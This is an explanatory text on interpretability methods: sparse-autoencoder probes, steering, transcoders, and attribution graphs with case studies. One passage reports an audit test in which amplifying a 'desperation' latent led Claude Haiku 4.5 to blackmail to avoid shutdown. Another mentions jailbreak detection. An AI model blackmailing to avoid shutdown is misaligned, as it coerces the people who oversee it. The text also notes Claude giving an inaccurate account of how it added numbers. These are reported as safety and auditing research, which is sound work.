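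Kantamneni and colleagues compared SAE probes with five standard methods on 113 classification tasks, such as recognising ungrammatical sentences or front-page headlines. Each SAE probe used the 16 or 128 latents whose average activations differed most between the two classes. The researchers chose the best method for each task on validation data, then tested whether having SAE probes among the options improved performance on new data. With plenty of balanced data, they chose an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and adding SAE probes lowered average performance slightly.

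The researchers had expected SAEs to help more when labels were scarce, unbalanced or partly wrong, because a classifier that starts from meaningful units should need less evidence. They found no improvement on average in any of these conditions. SAE probes also often did worse when the test texts differed from the training texts. One latent detected the phrase "living room" almost perfectly in English, with an AUC (the chance that it ranks a random positive example above a random negative one) of 0.99. The AUC fell to 0.64 on French translations because the latent never fired on the French phrase, so the label "living room" was too broad.

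An earlier Anthropic study reported a small advantage for SAE probes on one dataset. Kantamneni and colleagues show how a weak comparison can produce such a result. SAE probes that used latents from the whole text beat ordinary probes that saw only the last token on 19.6% of tasks. When the ordinary probes could also use the whole text, the figure fell to 8.7%. *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing* reports that promising results repeatedly disappeared in this way, although the researchers had wanted SAEs to win.

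Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported a similar result in March 2025. They trained classifiers to detect harmful intent in users' prompts and tested them on new kinds of jailbreak (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards). Linear probes worked almost perfectly and SAE-based probes did worse. This result contributed to the team's decision to give basic SAE research a lower priority.

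These comparisons don't settle whether the latents are the model's own units. As Kantamneni and colleagues acknowledge, a linear probe can find almost any direction with enough labelled examples, so even a perfect dictionary might offer little advantage over a probe.

### Steering towards a known concept

*AxBench* (2025) compared methods for making a model bring a chosen concept, such as baseball, into its answers. GPT-4o scored each answer 0, 1 or 2 on each of three criteria: fluency, following the instruction and including the concept. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three, so scores of 2, 2 and 1 give 1.5, and a zero on any of them gives 0. SAEs did worse than several simple methods, and prompting was by far the most effective.

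Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, argue that this comparison underrated SAEs because it relied on automatically written labels and used one steering strength for every latent. They matched latents to the tags that users had given posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, kept the best matches that also affected the output, and chose a strength for each latent. With these changes, SAE steering on Gemma 2 performed nearly as well as LoRA, a method that trains a small addition to the model's weights, but still did worse than prompting.

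This is good evidence that poor labels and settings caused much of the earlier failure. But choosing the best matches shows only that some latents steer well, not that an SAE has a good latent for every concept someone might want. Choosing them also requires labelled data, which removes a main advantage of SAEs. Jørgensen and Hansen suggest that the comparison with prompting can seem unfair, since developers train these models to follow instructions. But prompting is available and works better for someone who just wants more mentions of baseball.

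### Finding something unexpected

A stronger defence is that SAEs are mainly for discovering concepts nobody thought to look for. In an example from Templeton and colleagues, a user asked Claude to forget a word. Claude said it had, although a transformer can't delete part of its prompt. The researchers looked at the active latents and found one for internal conflicts and dilemmas. When they turned it up to twice its maximum, Claude revealed the word and explained that it couldn't forget words. They say they might not have predicted that this concept would be involved, whereas training a probe requires choosing a concept first.

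For a few cases, they also made directions by subtracting activations on negative examples from activations on positive ones, using the same small sets of examples that had led them to the latents. They couldn't interpret any of these directions, and most failed to steer the model as expected. This favours SAEs when there are only a few examples, but the comparison was small and gives little evidence about probes with more data.

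Kantamneni and colleagues had a similar experience with a dataset of human- and AI-written texts. An SAE latent for punctuation separated the two surprisingly well, which led them to notice that the AI texts more often ended with a full stop. They later found that an ordinary probe could reveal the same flaw if they looked at which tokens activated it most across a large collection of text, so the SAE was not necessary to find it.

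Anthropic uses latents for this kind of exploration when it audits its models. Researchers look for important latents in conversations that show worrying behaviour, then use those latents to monitor other conversations. Der and colleagues describe this as valuable but unwieldy because there are so many activations to sort through. For the audit of Claude Opus 4.6, researchers compared contrasting prompts to isolate the relevant groups.

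Goel and colleagues also examined several latents related to "desperation" in a test where an AI assistant could use blackmail to avoid being shut down. Claude Haiku 4.5 normally recognised the scenario as a test and refused to take part. One of the latents connected to later latents about acting on desperation, while the others connected to latents about discussing it. Turning up the first latent led the model to blackmail, but turning up any of the others did not.

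These uses are realistic, but they lack a comparison with another search method. A fair test would give one team the latents and another team only the conversations and a capable language model to read them, then compare the problems each team found.

### Which claims survive

Many latents are easy to interpret, although a high interpretability score can reflect the text more than anything the model has learned. Many also affect the model's output, which researchers can show for a particular latent by changing its activation. When several latents activate on similar texts, those texts alone are a poor guide to what each latent does.

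An SAE does not give a unique or complete list of the model's own units. Its latents change with dictionary size and random seed, and they miss some of what the model uses. Still, some latents recur across SAEs, and different SAEs share subspaces, which suggests that they pick up real structure. Paulo and Belrose's description of the result as a "pragmatically useful decomposition" fits this evidence better than calling it a list of the model's own units.

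Probes and prompts are usually better than SAEs for detecting or steering towards a concept that people can already name. SAEs are more promising for exploration, where researchers can use them to form hypotheses and then test those by other means.

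## How an attribution graph is built

An SAE describes the state of a model at one point, but not the step that produced that state. Suppose a researcher has two SAEs, one just before an MLP layer and one just after it. At the token "Tower", a latent for "the previous token is 'Eiffel'" is active in the first, and a latent for "located in Paris" is active in the second. The SAEs don't show whether the first latent caused the second to activate.

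The four-number network from the Eiffel Tower example shows why this is difficult. Raising the number for "Eiffel" from 0 to 1 activates its neuron at "Tower" but has no effect at any other token. The strength of the connection depends on the rest of the input, and a typical SAE latent involves many such neurons. As Jacob Dunefsky, Philippe Chlenski and Neel Nanda explain in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, patching on one prompt might show that a latent for Polish surnames activates a later latent, but not whether English surnames would activate it on another prompt.

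### Transcoders

A transcoder avoids this problem by standing in for the whole MLP layer. It reads the layer's input x and predicts the layer's output using a few active latents:

f = ReLU(W_enc · x + b_enc)

TC(x) = W_dec · f + b_dec

Training minimises

‖MLP(x) − TC(x)‖² + λ · (f₁ + f₂ + … + f_M)

These equations are almost the same as an SAE's, but an SAE is trained to return x, while a transcoder is trained to return what the MLP layer would have computed from x. A transcoder is itself an MLP layer, much wider than the original and with far fewer units active at a time. Each of its ReLUs belongs to a single latent, so the original layer's neurons no longer lie between one latent and the next.

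If we ignore attention and normalisation for now, a latent in an earlier layer writes its decoder direction d, multiplied by its activation f, into the residual stream. A latent in a later layer at the same position reads the stream with its encoder direction e, so the earlier latent contributes f · (d · e) to the later one. If f is 2, d is (1, 2) and e is (2, 0.5), the contribution is 2 × (2 + 1) = 6. The dot product d · e is a virtual weight that is the same on every prompt, so the contribution changes only with f.

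Researchers can interpret some latents from the weights alone. Dunefsky and colleagues multiplied the encoder direction of a latent in GPT-2 Small's first layer by the embedding of every token in the vocabulary. The highest-scoring tokens were "oglu", "owsky", "zyk", "chenko" and "kowski", so the latent probably responds to European surnames, mainly Polish ones.

Training a transcoder to predict outputs did not seem to make its latents harder to interpret than an SAE's. In a blind test on Pythia-410M, the researchers found a clear pattern in 41 of 50 random transcoder latents and 38 of 50 random SAE latents.

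### Cross-layer transcoders

If every layer has its own transcoder, the same information often appears as a new latent in several successive layers. One reason is that in many models the residual stream's vector grows longer from layer to layer. Normalisation then shrinks whatever an early layer wrote, so later layers have to amplify any of that information that the model still uses.

Emmanuel Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic used a different design in *Circuit Tracing* (2025). In a cross-layer transcoder (CLT), each latent reads the residual stream at one layer but can write to the output of that MLP layer and every later one. Let x(l) be the vector that MLP layer l reads and y(l) that layer's true output. The CLT computes

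f(l) = JumpReLU(W_enc(l) · x(l))

ŷ(l) = W_dec(1→l) · f(1) + W_dec(2→l) · f(2) + … + W_dec(l→l) · f(l)

The prediction for layer 3, for example, adds up what the active latents of layers 1, 2 and 3 write there. Training minimises the squared error ‖y(l) − ŷ(l)‖², summed over all layers, plus a sparsity penalty summed over all latents:

λ · tanh(c · ‖d_i‖ · f_i)

Here d_i joins all of latent i's decoder directions into one long vector, so the CLT can't lower the penalty by shrinking activations and lengthening the directions. Tanh levels off at 1. If the quantity in the brackets rises from 0.5 to 2, tanh rises from 0.46 to 0.96, but a further rise to 4 adds only 0.04. A strongly active latent therefore adds little more to the penalty than a moderately active one, so this penalty is closer to a count of active latents than the L1 penalty is.

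Ameisen and colleagues trained CLTs on a small research model with 18 layers and on Claude 3.5 Haiku:

| Model | Latents in the largest CLT | Normalised reconstruction error | L0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18-layer model | 10 million | about 11.5% | 88 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 30 million | 21.7% | 235 |

Replacing all the MLP layers with the CLT gives a replacement model. For the 18-layer model, the best replacement model had the same most likely next token as the original on 50% of test prompts. The researchers kept only prompts that the original answered correctly with less than 80% confidence, to leave out trivial predictions, so this figure doesn't describe ordinary text. Still, a replacement model that differs from the original on half of these prompts is not good enough to explain it. Small errors in early layers change the inputs to later latents, so the errors build up.

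### Matching the original on one prompt

Ameisen and colleagues therefore build a local replacement model, which is valid for only one prompt. They run the original model on the prompt and record the difference between each MLP output and the CLT's prediction at each position. Adding these differences back as constants corrects every layer exactly. In the graph, each difference becomes an error node, which affects later nodes but has no inputs and no interpretation.

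They also freeze the normalisation divisors and, as Elhage and colleagues did, the attention patterns. The heads still move information between positions, but the graph can't show why a head attends where it does.

On this prompt, the local replacement model has exactly the same activations and outputs as the original model. It is built to match them, so the match isn't evidence that the two models work in the same way. A small change to an activation could still affect them differently. Researchers therefore have to test separately for mechanistic faithfulness, the degree to which the replacement computes in the same way as the original.

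These values are frozen to make the effect of one latent on another linear. A transformer has three main sources of non-linearity: the MLP layers, the softmax in attention, and the normalisation divisor. The transcoder replaces the MLP layers, and freezing makes the other two constant. The only remaining non-linear step is each latent's cut-off, which is applied after its inputs are summed.

The graph explains a latent's pre-activation, its value before the cut-off, because the contributions from its sources add up to that value but may not add up to the final activation. If one source contributes 3 and another −4, the pre-activation is −1, so the latent stays off and its final activation is 0. *DifFRACT* (2026), which applies the method to diffusion models, notes that the pre-activation is informative even when a latent is inactive. In this example, breaking it down by source shows that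 the second source suppressed the latent.

### Calculating the edges

The nodes of an attribution graph are the prompt's tokens, the active latents at each position, the error nodes, and a few likely output tokens. The edge from a source latent s to a target latent t is the source's activation times a weight:

A(s→t) = f_s · w(s→t)

w(s→t) = sum over layers l of e_t · J(l) · d_s(l)

The sum runs over the MLP layers that s writes to before t reads the stream. d_s(l) is what s writes at layer l per unit of activation, and e_t is the target's encoder direction. J(l) is a matrix of sensitivities, as in the Jacobian lens, but it is computed for one prompt with the attention patterns, divisors and MLP outputs held constant. It covers every route from the source's write to the target, both directly along the residual stream and through one or more attention heads.

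Suppose a latent at "Digital" has an activation of 2 and, per unit of activation, writes (1, 2) at one layer and (0, 1) at the next. A later head at the end of the prompt attends to "Digital" with a weight of 0.4, and its OV circuit swaps the two numbers in each vector, so it delivers 0.4 × (2, 1) and 0.4 × (1, 0). If the target's encoder direction is (2, 0.5), the weight from the latent to the target is 1.8 + 0.8 = 2.6, and the edge is 2 × 2.6 = 5.2.

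The software starts from a target and works backwards, using the same procedure that computes gradients in training, because following each route forwards would take far too long with thousands of latents. In the example, it starts with (2, 0.5) at the end of the prompt and carries this vector back through the head, which gives (0.2, 0.8) at "Digital". The dot products with (1, 2) and (0, 1) are again 1.8 and 0.8. One backward pass gives the edges to that target from every earlier latent, token and error node. The software repeats this for each target.

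In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) describe the procedure for transcoders that each cover one layer. For each output token, they start from its unembedding vector minus the average unembedding vector. They include enough tokens to cover 95% of the model's probability, up to ten, and limit the calculation to the 7,500 most influential latents. With these settings, building a graph takes seconds for a Qwen-3 model with 0.6 billion parameters and a minute or two for one with 14 billion.

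### Influence in a small graph

An edge shows only a direct effect, but a latent can also affect the output through other latents. In the following graph, T is a token, F and G are latents, R is an error node and Y is the output.

| From | To | Contribution | Share of the target's input |
|---|---|---|---|
| T | F | 4 | 1 |
| F | G | 3 | 0.75 |
| R | G | −1 | 0.25 |
| G | Y | 1.6 | 0.8 |
| F | Y | 0.4 | 0.2 |

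The last column gives each contribution's absolute value as a share of the total absolute value for that target. R's contribution to G is negative, but its share is positive, so influence measures the size of a node's effect, not its direction.

The strength of a path is the product of its shares, and a node's total influence on Y is the sum over all paths from that node to Y:

- G has one path, with strength 0.8.
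- F has a direct path of 0.2 and a path through G of 0.75 × 0.8 = 0.6, which add up to 0.8.
- T reaches Y only through F, so its influence is 1 × 0.8 = 0.8.
- R reaches Y through G, so its influence is 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.2.

For a large graph, researchers put the shares into a matrix A, with a row for each target and a column for each source. A contains all the paths of one step, A² those of two steps, and so on. The total influence is

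B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

where I is the identity matrix. If the graph includes several output tokens, their rows of B are averaged, weighted by each token's probability.

All influence starts at a token or an error node. The replacement score is the share that starts at tokens, here 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.2) = 0.8. The completeness score is more lenient. It is the average fraction of each node's direct input that comes from non-error nodes, with more influential nodes weighted more heavily. In the example, this fraction is 1 for F and Y and 0.75 for G. If F and G are each weighted by their influence of 0.8 and Y is weighted by 1, the score is (0.8 + 0.6 + 1) / 2.6 = 0.92.

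Both scores describe how much of the local replacement model runs through nodes that a person might be able to interpret. They don't measure mechanistic faithfulness.

### Pruning

Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges. The pruning algorithm ranks the nodes by influence and keeps the top nodes that account for about 80% of the total influence. It then ranks the remaining edges and keeps those that account for about 98%. In Ameisen and colleagues' graphs, this typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and one edge in 500, and lowers completeness by about 20%.

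They chose these thresholds by hand. For one acronym prompt, they show what different node thresholds do:

| Node threshold | Nodes left | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 236 | 0.87 |
| 0.9 | 137 | 0.83 |
| 0.8 (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 0.7 | 27 | 0.58 |

The scores fall because anything pruning removes now counts as error. In the small graph, removing F would reduce the replacement score from 0.8 to 0, because T has no other route to Y.

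Researchers can also make graphs smaller by training transcoders with fewer active latents. A joint report on replications by Anthropic, Google DeepMind and three other organisations (introduced by Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath) describes experiments on GPT-2 that combined this approach with pruning. The best results came from training transcoders with about five to ten times as many active latents as the final graph should have, then pruning the graph to the desired size.

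### Grouping latents into supernodes

A pruned graph often still has hundreds of nodes, many with similar roles. On a prompt containing "Digital", for instance, three latents responded to the word in different contexts and spellings. If all that matters is that the word starts with D, a researcher can group the three into one supernode.

Ameisen and colleagues calculate the edge between two supernodes as a weighted average. For each latent in the target supernode, they add up the shares of its input that come from the source supernode. They weight each latent's total by the share of its input that comes from outside the target supernode. Suppose one target latent gets all its input from outside, including 0.6 from the source supernode, and another gets half its input from outside, including 0.2 from the source supernode. The edge is then (1 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.2) / 1.5 = 0.47.

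Grouping latents is a matter of judgement. The researchers wanted the latents in a group to promote one another and to push later nodes in the same direction. They tried clustering latents automatically, but no method produced all the groups they needed. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) proposes another clustering method to reduce this manual work. Until such methods are reliable, a diagram of grouped latents reflects a person's choices as well as the model's computation.

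### Reading a graph: the acronym "DAG"

Ameisen and colleagues gave the 18-layer model the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", which it completed with "DAG". The organisation is fictional, so the model had to construct the acronym. It writes "DAG" as a single token, so it had to combine the three initials before writing any of them.

The graph has three main paths, which begin at "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group". Latents for each word feed into latents at the end of the prompt, labelled "say D_", "say _A" and "say _G", that promote the word's initial in the right position. Some of these feed into "say DA_" and then "say DAG", which raises the logit of "DAG". Each group of latents also has a direct edge to the output. Other latents represent being inside an acronym, or just after an N at the start of one.

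"National" has hardly any influence in the graph. The researchers suspect that it mainly affects where the heads attend, which the graph leaves out.

To test the graph, the researchers reversed the sign of each latent's activation in the original model, one supernode at a time, and measured the effects on the other supernodes and on the output. Suppressing the latents for a word also suppressed the latents for its initial. The "Say DA_" supernode weakened when they suppressed either "Digital" or "Analytics", as expected from the graph.

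Intervening on a cross-layer latent by adding its directions at each layer during a run could count the same effect twice. If the latent writes to layers 2 and 3, for example, what it writes at layer 3 may already include a consequence of what happened at layer 2. The researchers instead calculate the changed MLP outputs for a range of layers in advance, hold them fixed, and let only the layers after that range respond, a method they call constrained patching.

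The choice of range affects the result. "Analytics" works mostly through groups in layer 13 and later. If the range includes those layers, the later groups can't respond, so the measured effect on "DAG" should shrink. For each supernode, the researchers reported the range that suppressed "DAG" the most, which makes the results look as strong as possible.

Some of the agreement is also nearly automatic, because the experiments kept the attention patterns frozen and a direct edge is calculated from the same directions that the intervention changes. An effect of "Digital" on "say D_" is therefore weak evidence that the graph is right. The effects further along, on "say DA_" and on the output, are a better test.

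Reversing the "say _A" or "say DA_" supernode barely changed the output. Setting "say _A" to minus five times its normal value did have an effect, but this is much further from anything the model does by itself. The researchers point out that the "say _A" group contained only one latent, compared with six for "say D_", and that its influence was indirect. The experiments support the broad account that the model combines initials into an acronym, but they don't confirm the exact strength of each edge.

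### Which units work best

The same procedure works with per-layer transcoders, or even with the model's own neurons. Ameisen and colleagues compared both with CLTs on the 18-layer model. They set weak neuron activations to zero and kept the stronger ones, which are easier to interpret. Both types of transcoder gave substantially better results than the neurons, and CLTs did best.

CLTs' advantage was clearest in the replacement score. On the prompt "Examiner interviews are available via", which the model completes with "telephone", the CLT graph scored 0.61 and the per-layer graph 0.37. Their completeness scores were almost the same, at 0.80 and 0.78. The per-layer graph's replacement score may be lower because its longer chains have more places where error can enter. If each step gets 10% of its input from error nodes, 0.9⁷ = 48% of the influence can be traced back to the start through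 seven steps, compared with 81% through two.

Shorter chains are easier to read, too. For the analogy "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", the per-layer graph contained a seven-step path made up entirely of latents for Copenhagen. The CLT graph reduced this path to latents in the first layer.

But the shorter CLT graph leaves out an interaction that appears in the per-layer graph, where Copenhagen latents activate a Denmark latent and the two groups then reinforce each other through later layers. If the original model works this way, the CLT gets the right output by a shortcut and is mechanistically unfaithful.

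CLTs also need more memory. A per-layer latent has one decoder direction, while a CLT latent has one for every MLP layer it can write to. With 17 MLP layers, as in the 18-layer model, a CLT has nine times as many decoder parameters as per-layer transcoders with the same total number of latents. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that training a CLT with 2 million latents on Gemma 2 2B would take about 210 hours on one H100 GPU, and that training one with 5 million latents on the 9-billion-parameter version would take about 3,800 hours. They found that CLTs still did at least as well as per-layer transcoders for the same training compute, because they needed fewer latents.

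The replications on GPT-2 and Llama 3.2 1B also favoured CLTs, though Lindsey and colleagues describe the per-layer results on GPT-2 as not dramatically worse. They report one attempt to improve the graphs by training the transcoders to match the model's output probabilities. On GPT-2, this narrowed the gap between the two sets of probabilities from 0.33 to 0.20, but the replacement score dropped slightly, from 0.723 to 0.705, so a replacement model that predicts text better doesn't necessarily give a more complete graph.

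The case against neurons is less settled. Arora and colleagues later found that neurons are as sparse a set of units as SAE latents, which suggests that the earlier result may depend on how researchers select and score the neurons. Neurons also have no reconstruction error, because they are part of the original model.

### Making graphs with open tools

Anthropic released open-source software for the method in May 2025, together with a free web interface on Neuronpedia. Two participants in its fellowship programme and their mentors developed the library, circuit-tracer. The user chooses a model and a set of trained transcoders and enters a prompt, and the library computes a matrix of direct effects (Hanna, Piotrowski et al., 2025, *circuit-tracer*). It then prunes the graph and opens it in a browser, where the user can inspect latents, label them and group them into supernodes. The user can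 also set chosen latents to new values and see how the output changes.

Transcoders are often much larger than the model they explain, so the library loads their decoders from disk only when they are needed. According to PyPI's *circuit-tracer* page, which describes a fork of the library, Gemma 2 2B runs on Google Colab's free GPUs. The page also lists transcoders for Gemma 3 models of up to 27 billion parameters. Neuronpedia's users had made more than 7,000 graphs by the time of the joint replication report.

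A model without published transcoders is harder to study, because someone has to train them first. In *CLT-Forge*, Draye, Palit and colleagues (2026) present an open library for training cross-layer transcoders (CLTs). They trained a CLT with about a million latents on Llama 3.2 1B in 17 hours, using eight H100s and 300 million tokens of text. Compression reduced the stored activations from about 20 terabytes to 4. They report replacement scores of about 0.8 and completeness scores of about 0.95, but these don't show whether their CLTs are better or worse than Anthropic's, because the models and prompts were different.

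In ARENA's exercises on attribution graphs, learners build a graph themselves before using any of these tools. According to *New ARENA material*, the exercises take about one to two days. Learners start with gradients between SAE latents and then move on to transcoders. To build the graph, they write the hooks that freeze parts of the model, run the backward passes that give the edges, and code the pruning. They then switch to circuit-tracer, which lets them work with supernodes and run interventions without managing each gradient themselves.

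## What attribution graphs have shown

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) used attribution graphs to study Claude 3.5 Haiku, then Anthropic's lightweight commercial model. They treated each graph as a hypothesis and tested it by changing the activations of latents in Claude itself. Three of their cases examine how the model recalls a fact, writes a rhyme and adds two numbers.

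### The capital of the state containing Dallas

Claude completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It could do this in two steps, by identifying the state as Texas and then finding the capital of Texas, or it could have memorised a link between Dallas and Austin.

In the graph, latents for "Dallas" activate latents for "Texas", and latents for "capital" activate a "say a capital" group. "Texas" and "say a capital" then both feed into "say Austin". The Dallas latents also connect directly to the Austin ones.

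The researchers suppressed one group of features at a time by setting it to a negative multiple of its normal activation. Suppressing "Dallas" weakened "Texas" and "say Austin" but barely affected "say a capital", and Claude output other state capitals. When they suppressed "say a capital" instead, Claude's answer was no longer a capital.

They then ran the prompt with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas" to find latents for California. Back on the Dallas prompt, they suppressed the Texas latents and activated the California ones, and Claude answered "Sacramento". This is better evidence than the suppression results, because many kinds of damage could stop Claude from saying "Austin", but few would make it name California's capital. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026), a philosophical paper, adds that the latents belong to the transcoder but the answer comes from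 the original model. If the transcoder misrepresented Claude's computation, its predictions would tend to fail when tested on the original model. The swap doesn't show how much the direct route from Dallas to Austin normally contributes.

*LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (Patel, Zhang and Hu, 2026) tested 100 questions of this kind on Gemma 2 2B, half about US states and half about countries, using GPT-5 mini to describe the latents and sort them into groups. GPT-5 mini found a group for the intermediate state or country in 97 cases. In two of the other three it overlooked relevant latents, and in the third the pruned graph had none. Setting that group's activations to zero made the correct answer less likely, and doubling them made it more likely, even on questions Gemma had got wrong. So the two-step route also occurs in a model other than Claude and on questions other than the one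 about Dallas.

### A rhyme chosen before the line begins

Given "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" as the first line of a couplet, Claude continues "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The graph for "rabbit" led back to the line break before the second line, although Lindsey and colleagues had expected Claude to improvise the line and find a rhyme at the end. Latents for the sound of "grab it" activate latents at the line break for possible last words, including "rabbit" and "habit". The rabbit latents also appear in the graph for the earlier word "like", where they promote latents for comparisons.

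When the researchers suppressed "rabbit" at the line break, Claude wrote a different line that led naturally to "habit". Steering at other tokens did not change the last word. They then injected "rabbit" or "green" in 25 randomly chosen poems, and Claude ended the line with the injected word 70% of the time. After "The silver moon casts its gentle light", the "green" injection produced "Upon the meadow's verdant green", which doesn't rhyme with "light".

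The 70% measures how reliably an injected latent controls the ending, not how often Claude plans by itself. The researchers found latents for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. In the other poems, Claude may not have planned the ending, or the transcoder may have no latents for the planned words.

Claude's weights are not public, so outside researchers can only test whether other models do the same. Hanna and Ameisen studied Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. (Ameisen was also a lead researcher on *Circuit Tracing*, so the study isn't fully independent.) They say a model is planning only if its representation of a future word causes it both to produce that word (forward planning) and to write a context that suits the word (backward planning).

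One test used prompts such as "Someone who handles financial records is". A model that is about to say "accountant" should continue with "an". The largest model produced "an" in more than 80% of the cases that called for it, while the two smallest always said "a". The graphs contained "accountant" latents that fed into latents for the right article. Setting the latents for the planned word to zero made "an" less likely. Multiplying them by five on prompts that a model had got wrong made "an" more likely, including in the models with 4 and 8 billion parameters. These effects were much weaker when the researchers held all other latents fixed, so the planned word affects the article largely through intermediate steps.

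The results for couplets were different. Hanna and Ameisen replaced the latents for the rhyme sound at the end of the first line with those for another sound. The larger models then produced the new rhyme about 40% of the time, which is evidence of forward planning. To test for backward planning, the researchers removed the last word from both the original second line and the one written under steering, then let the steered model finish each. It produced the new rhyme about equally often for both lines, so the wording of the steered line had not made that rhyme more likely. The graphs show that these models usually retrieve the rhyme sound only near the end of the second line.

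This shows that a model can rhyme without planning the line around its last word. It doesn't contradict the result for Claude, which is a different model.

### Adding 36 and 59

For the prompt "calc: 36+59=", the researchers could label latents unusually precisely because they could record each one's activation on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. The graph for the answer, 95, has parallel paths. One path computes the last digit: latents for "ends in 6" and "ends in 9" activate a latent for that combination, which activates a latent for "the sum ends in 5". Another path estimates the size of the answer by adding something near 36 to something near 60 to get "the sum is near 92". Together, the two results give 95.

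*Circuit Tracing* explains why the last-digit path needs a latent for the combination. Before the cut-off is applied, a latent's value is the sum of a contribution from the first number and a contribution from the second. Its values for 1 + 4 and 2 + 3 therefore have the same total as its values for 1 + 3 and 2 + 4. If it fires for both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, it must also fire for at least one of 1 + 3 and 2 + 4, so it cannot recognise "the sum is 5" in a single step.

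The researchers tested the graph by reversing the sign of one group of latents at a time:

| Group reversed | Claude's answer |
|---|---|
| "ends in 6" | 98 |
| "ends in 9" | 91 |
| "ends in 6 plus ends in 9" | spread over a range of about 5 |
| "the sum ends in 95" | spread over a wider range |

Reversing "ends in 6" suppressed the rest of the last-digit path but left the size estimate mostly intact, and Claude answered 98. The last digit changed while the tens digit stayed the same, which supports the claim that the paths are separate. The experiment doesn't show what Claude calculates when one input is missing. If Claude, without the 6, got 98 by adding 9 to itself and keeping the 8 from 18, then without the 9 it should add 6 to itself and answer 92, but it answered 91. The researchers warn that such "numerology" needs to be taken with a grain of salt.

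An academic citation provides a better test of the last-digit path. When Claude predicted 1995 as the year of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, the latent for 6 plus 9 was active. Those digits fit because adding 36 to 1959, the year before the journal's founding, gives 1995. Replacing the latent with one for 9 plus 9 changed the predicted year to 1998, as expected from the graph.

When Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude how it had added the numbers, it described the school method of carrying the 1. The graph for that conversation contained the same parallel paths as before and no sign of carrying. People can also easily misread such latents without the plots of all 10,000 sums. From text examples alone, the researchers had thought that a latent for "6 plus 9" meant "the sum ends in 5". Patel and colleagues found that their automatic labels were also too coarse to capture the structure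 of arithmetic.

### A mechanism that researchers already knew

Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* compares an attribution graph with an earlier explanation of how GPT-2 Small continues "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17" with a number above 11. Hanna, Liu and Variengien had shown in 2023 that certain MLP neurons produce this behavior by promoting later years and suppressing earlier ones.

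Goodfire trained a cross-layer transcoder with about 590,000 latents and built a graph for this prompt. It then varied the starting year and calculated which final years each influential latent promoted. Several latents activated just before the larger numbers in a sequence, as hoped. But the latent that contributed most to the answer "18" mainly promoted years above 60, whatever the starting year, so it could promote 62 even when the starting year was 1790. Another had an effect only when the starting year was 11. A third, which ranked 14th of 137 in influence, promoted small numbers, the opposite of what the task requires.

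Goodfire regards this as a successful replication, and the graph did find relevant latents without the laborious experiments of the original study. But the graph alone would have led to a messier account than the one researchers already had. This may be partly because Goodfire chose latents from one prompt, while the earlier study combined many prompts. Goodfire also calculated each latent's direct contribution separately, which may not reflect how the latents work together.

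### Graphs for pictures

Yang, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Circuit Tracing in Vision–Language Models*, extended the method to Gemma 3 4B, which accepts images as well as text. They trained a transcoder for each of its 34 language-model layers. In one experiment, they gave the model a picture of Mars with the text "This is the planet". When they suppressed the visual latents for Mars and activated those for Earth, the later latents and the answer changed to match Earth.

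Other graphs suggested explanations for more surprising behaviour. The model miscounted the fingers in a picture of a six-fingered hand, possibly because latents for hands strongly activated the "five" circuit. A picture of "1+2" activated visual latents for the numeral 3, so the model may do some of the arithmetic visually.

These results are weaker than the ones for Claude. Yang and colleagues ran their interventions on a replacement model, in which transcoders had replaced the MLP layers, and judged the effects by inspection. The experiments therefore show that the replacement model responds as the graph predicts, but not that the original model does.

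### How well the graphs predict the original model

In one of the broader tests reported in *Circuit Tracing*, the researchers ablated every latent in the graphs for 20 prompts and measured how much the activations of later latents changed in the original model. The Spearman correlation between these changes and the influence predicted by the graphs was 0.72.

Spearman correlation compares only rankings. Suppose a graph gives three latents an influence of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 on a later one, and ablating them changes it by 1%, 2% and 90%. The correlation is 1, although the graph badly underestimates the third latent. A correlation of 0.72 is a good reason to use graphs to choose which latents to test first, but it doesn't justify trusting the strength of any one connection. Nor does it show whether a connection is positive or negative, because the test ignored signs. As with the acronym graph,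 some of the agreement is nearly automatic for direct connections.

*DifFRACT* reports comparable agreement from a similar test on the original version of FLUX.1, an image generator. The test's 86 target latents came from the paper's own case studies, so they are not an independent sample.

In a second test, the researchers made the same change to the local replacement model and the original, then compared their responses. One layer later, the responses had a cosine similarity of about 0.8. For example, the original might change by (1, 0) and the replacement by (0.8, 0.6). The replacement gets most of the change right, but it also changes by 0.6 in a direction in which the original doesn't move. The squared error in this example is 0.4, about the same as the researchers measured.

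Agreement fell with each further layer, and errors in the size of the response grew faster than errors in its direction. Claims that one latent affects another in the next layer or two are therefore much safer than claims about long chains. The detailed results are for the 18-layer research model, and the same figures may not hold for Claude.

The case studies look more successful than these figures suggest, partly because the researchers typically used the layer range with the largest effect, as they did for the acronym. Suppose suppressing a group lowers the answer's logit by 0.2, 0.3, 1.5 and 0.4 in four ranges. The 1.5 shows that the group can affect the answer, but the average effect is only 0.6, and trying four ranges makes a group with no real role more likely to look important. The researchers have to choose a range, because one that is too wide blocks indirect effects, but they could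 reduce the bias by choosing it on some prompts and testing it on others. The 0.72 isn't biased in this way, because that test used a fixed range of three layers for every latent.

Researchers also choose how strong to make an intervention. To make Claude give synonyms instead of antonyms, for example, Lindsey and colleagues had to activate the synonym latents at six times their normal level. But they fixed their labels and groups before measuring any effects, so they couldn't adjust those to fit the results.

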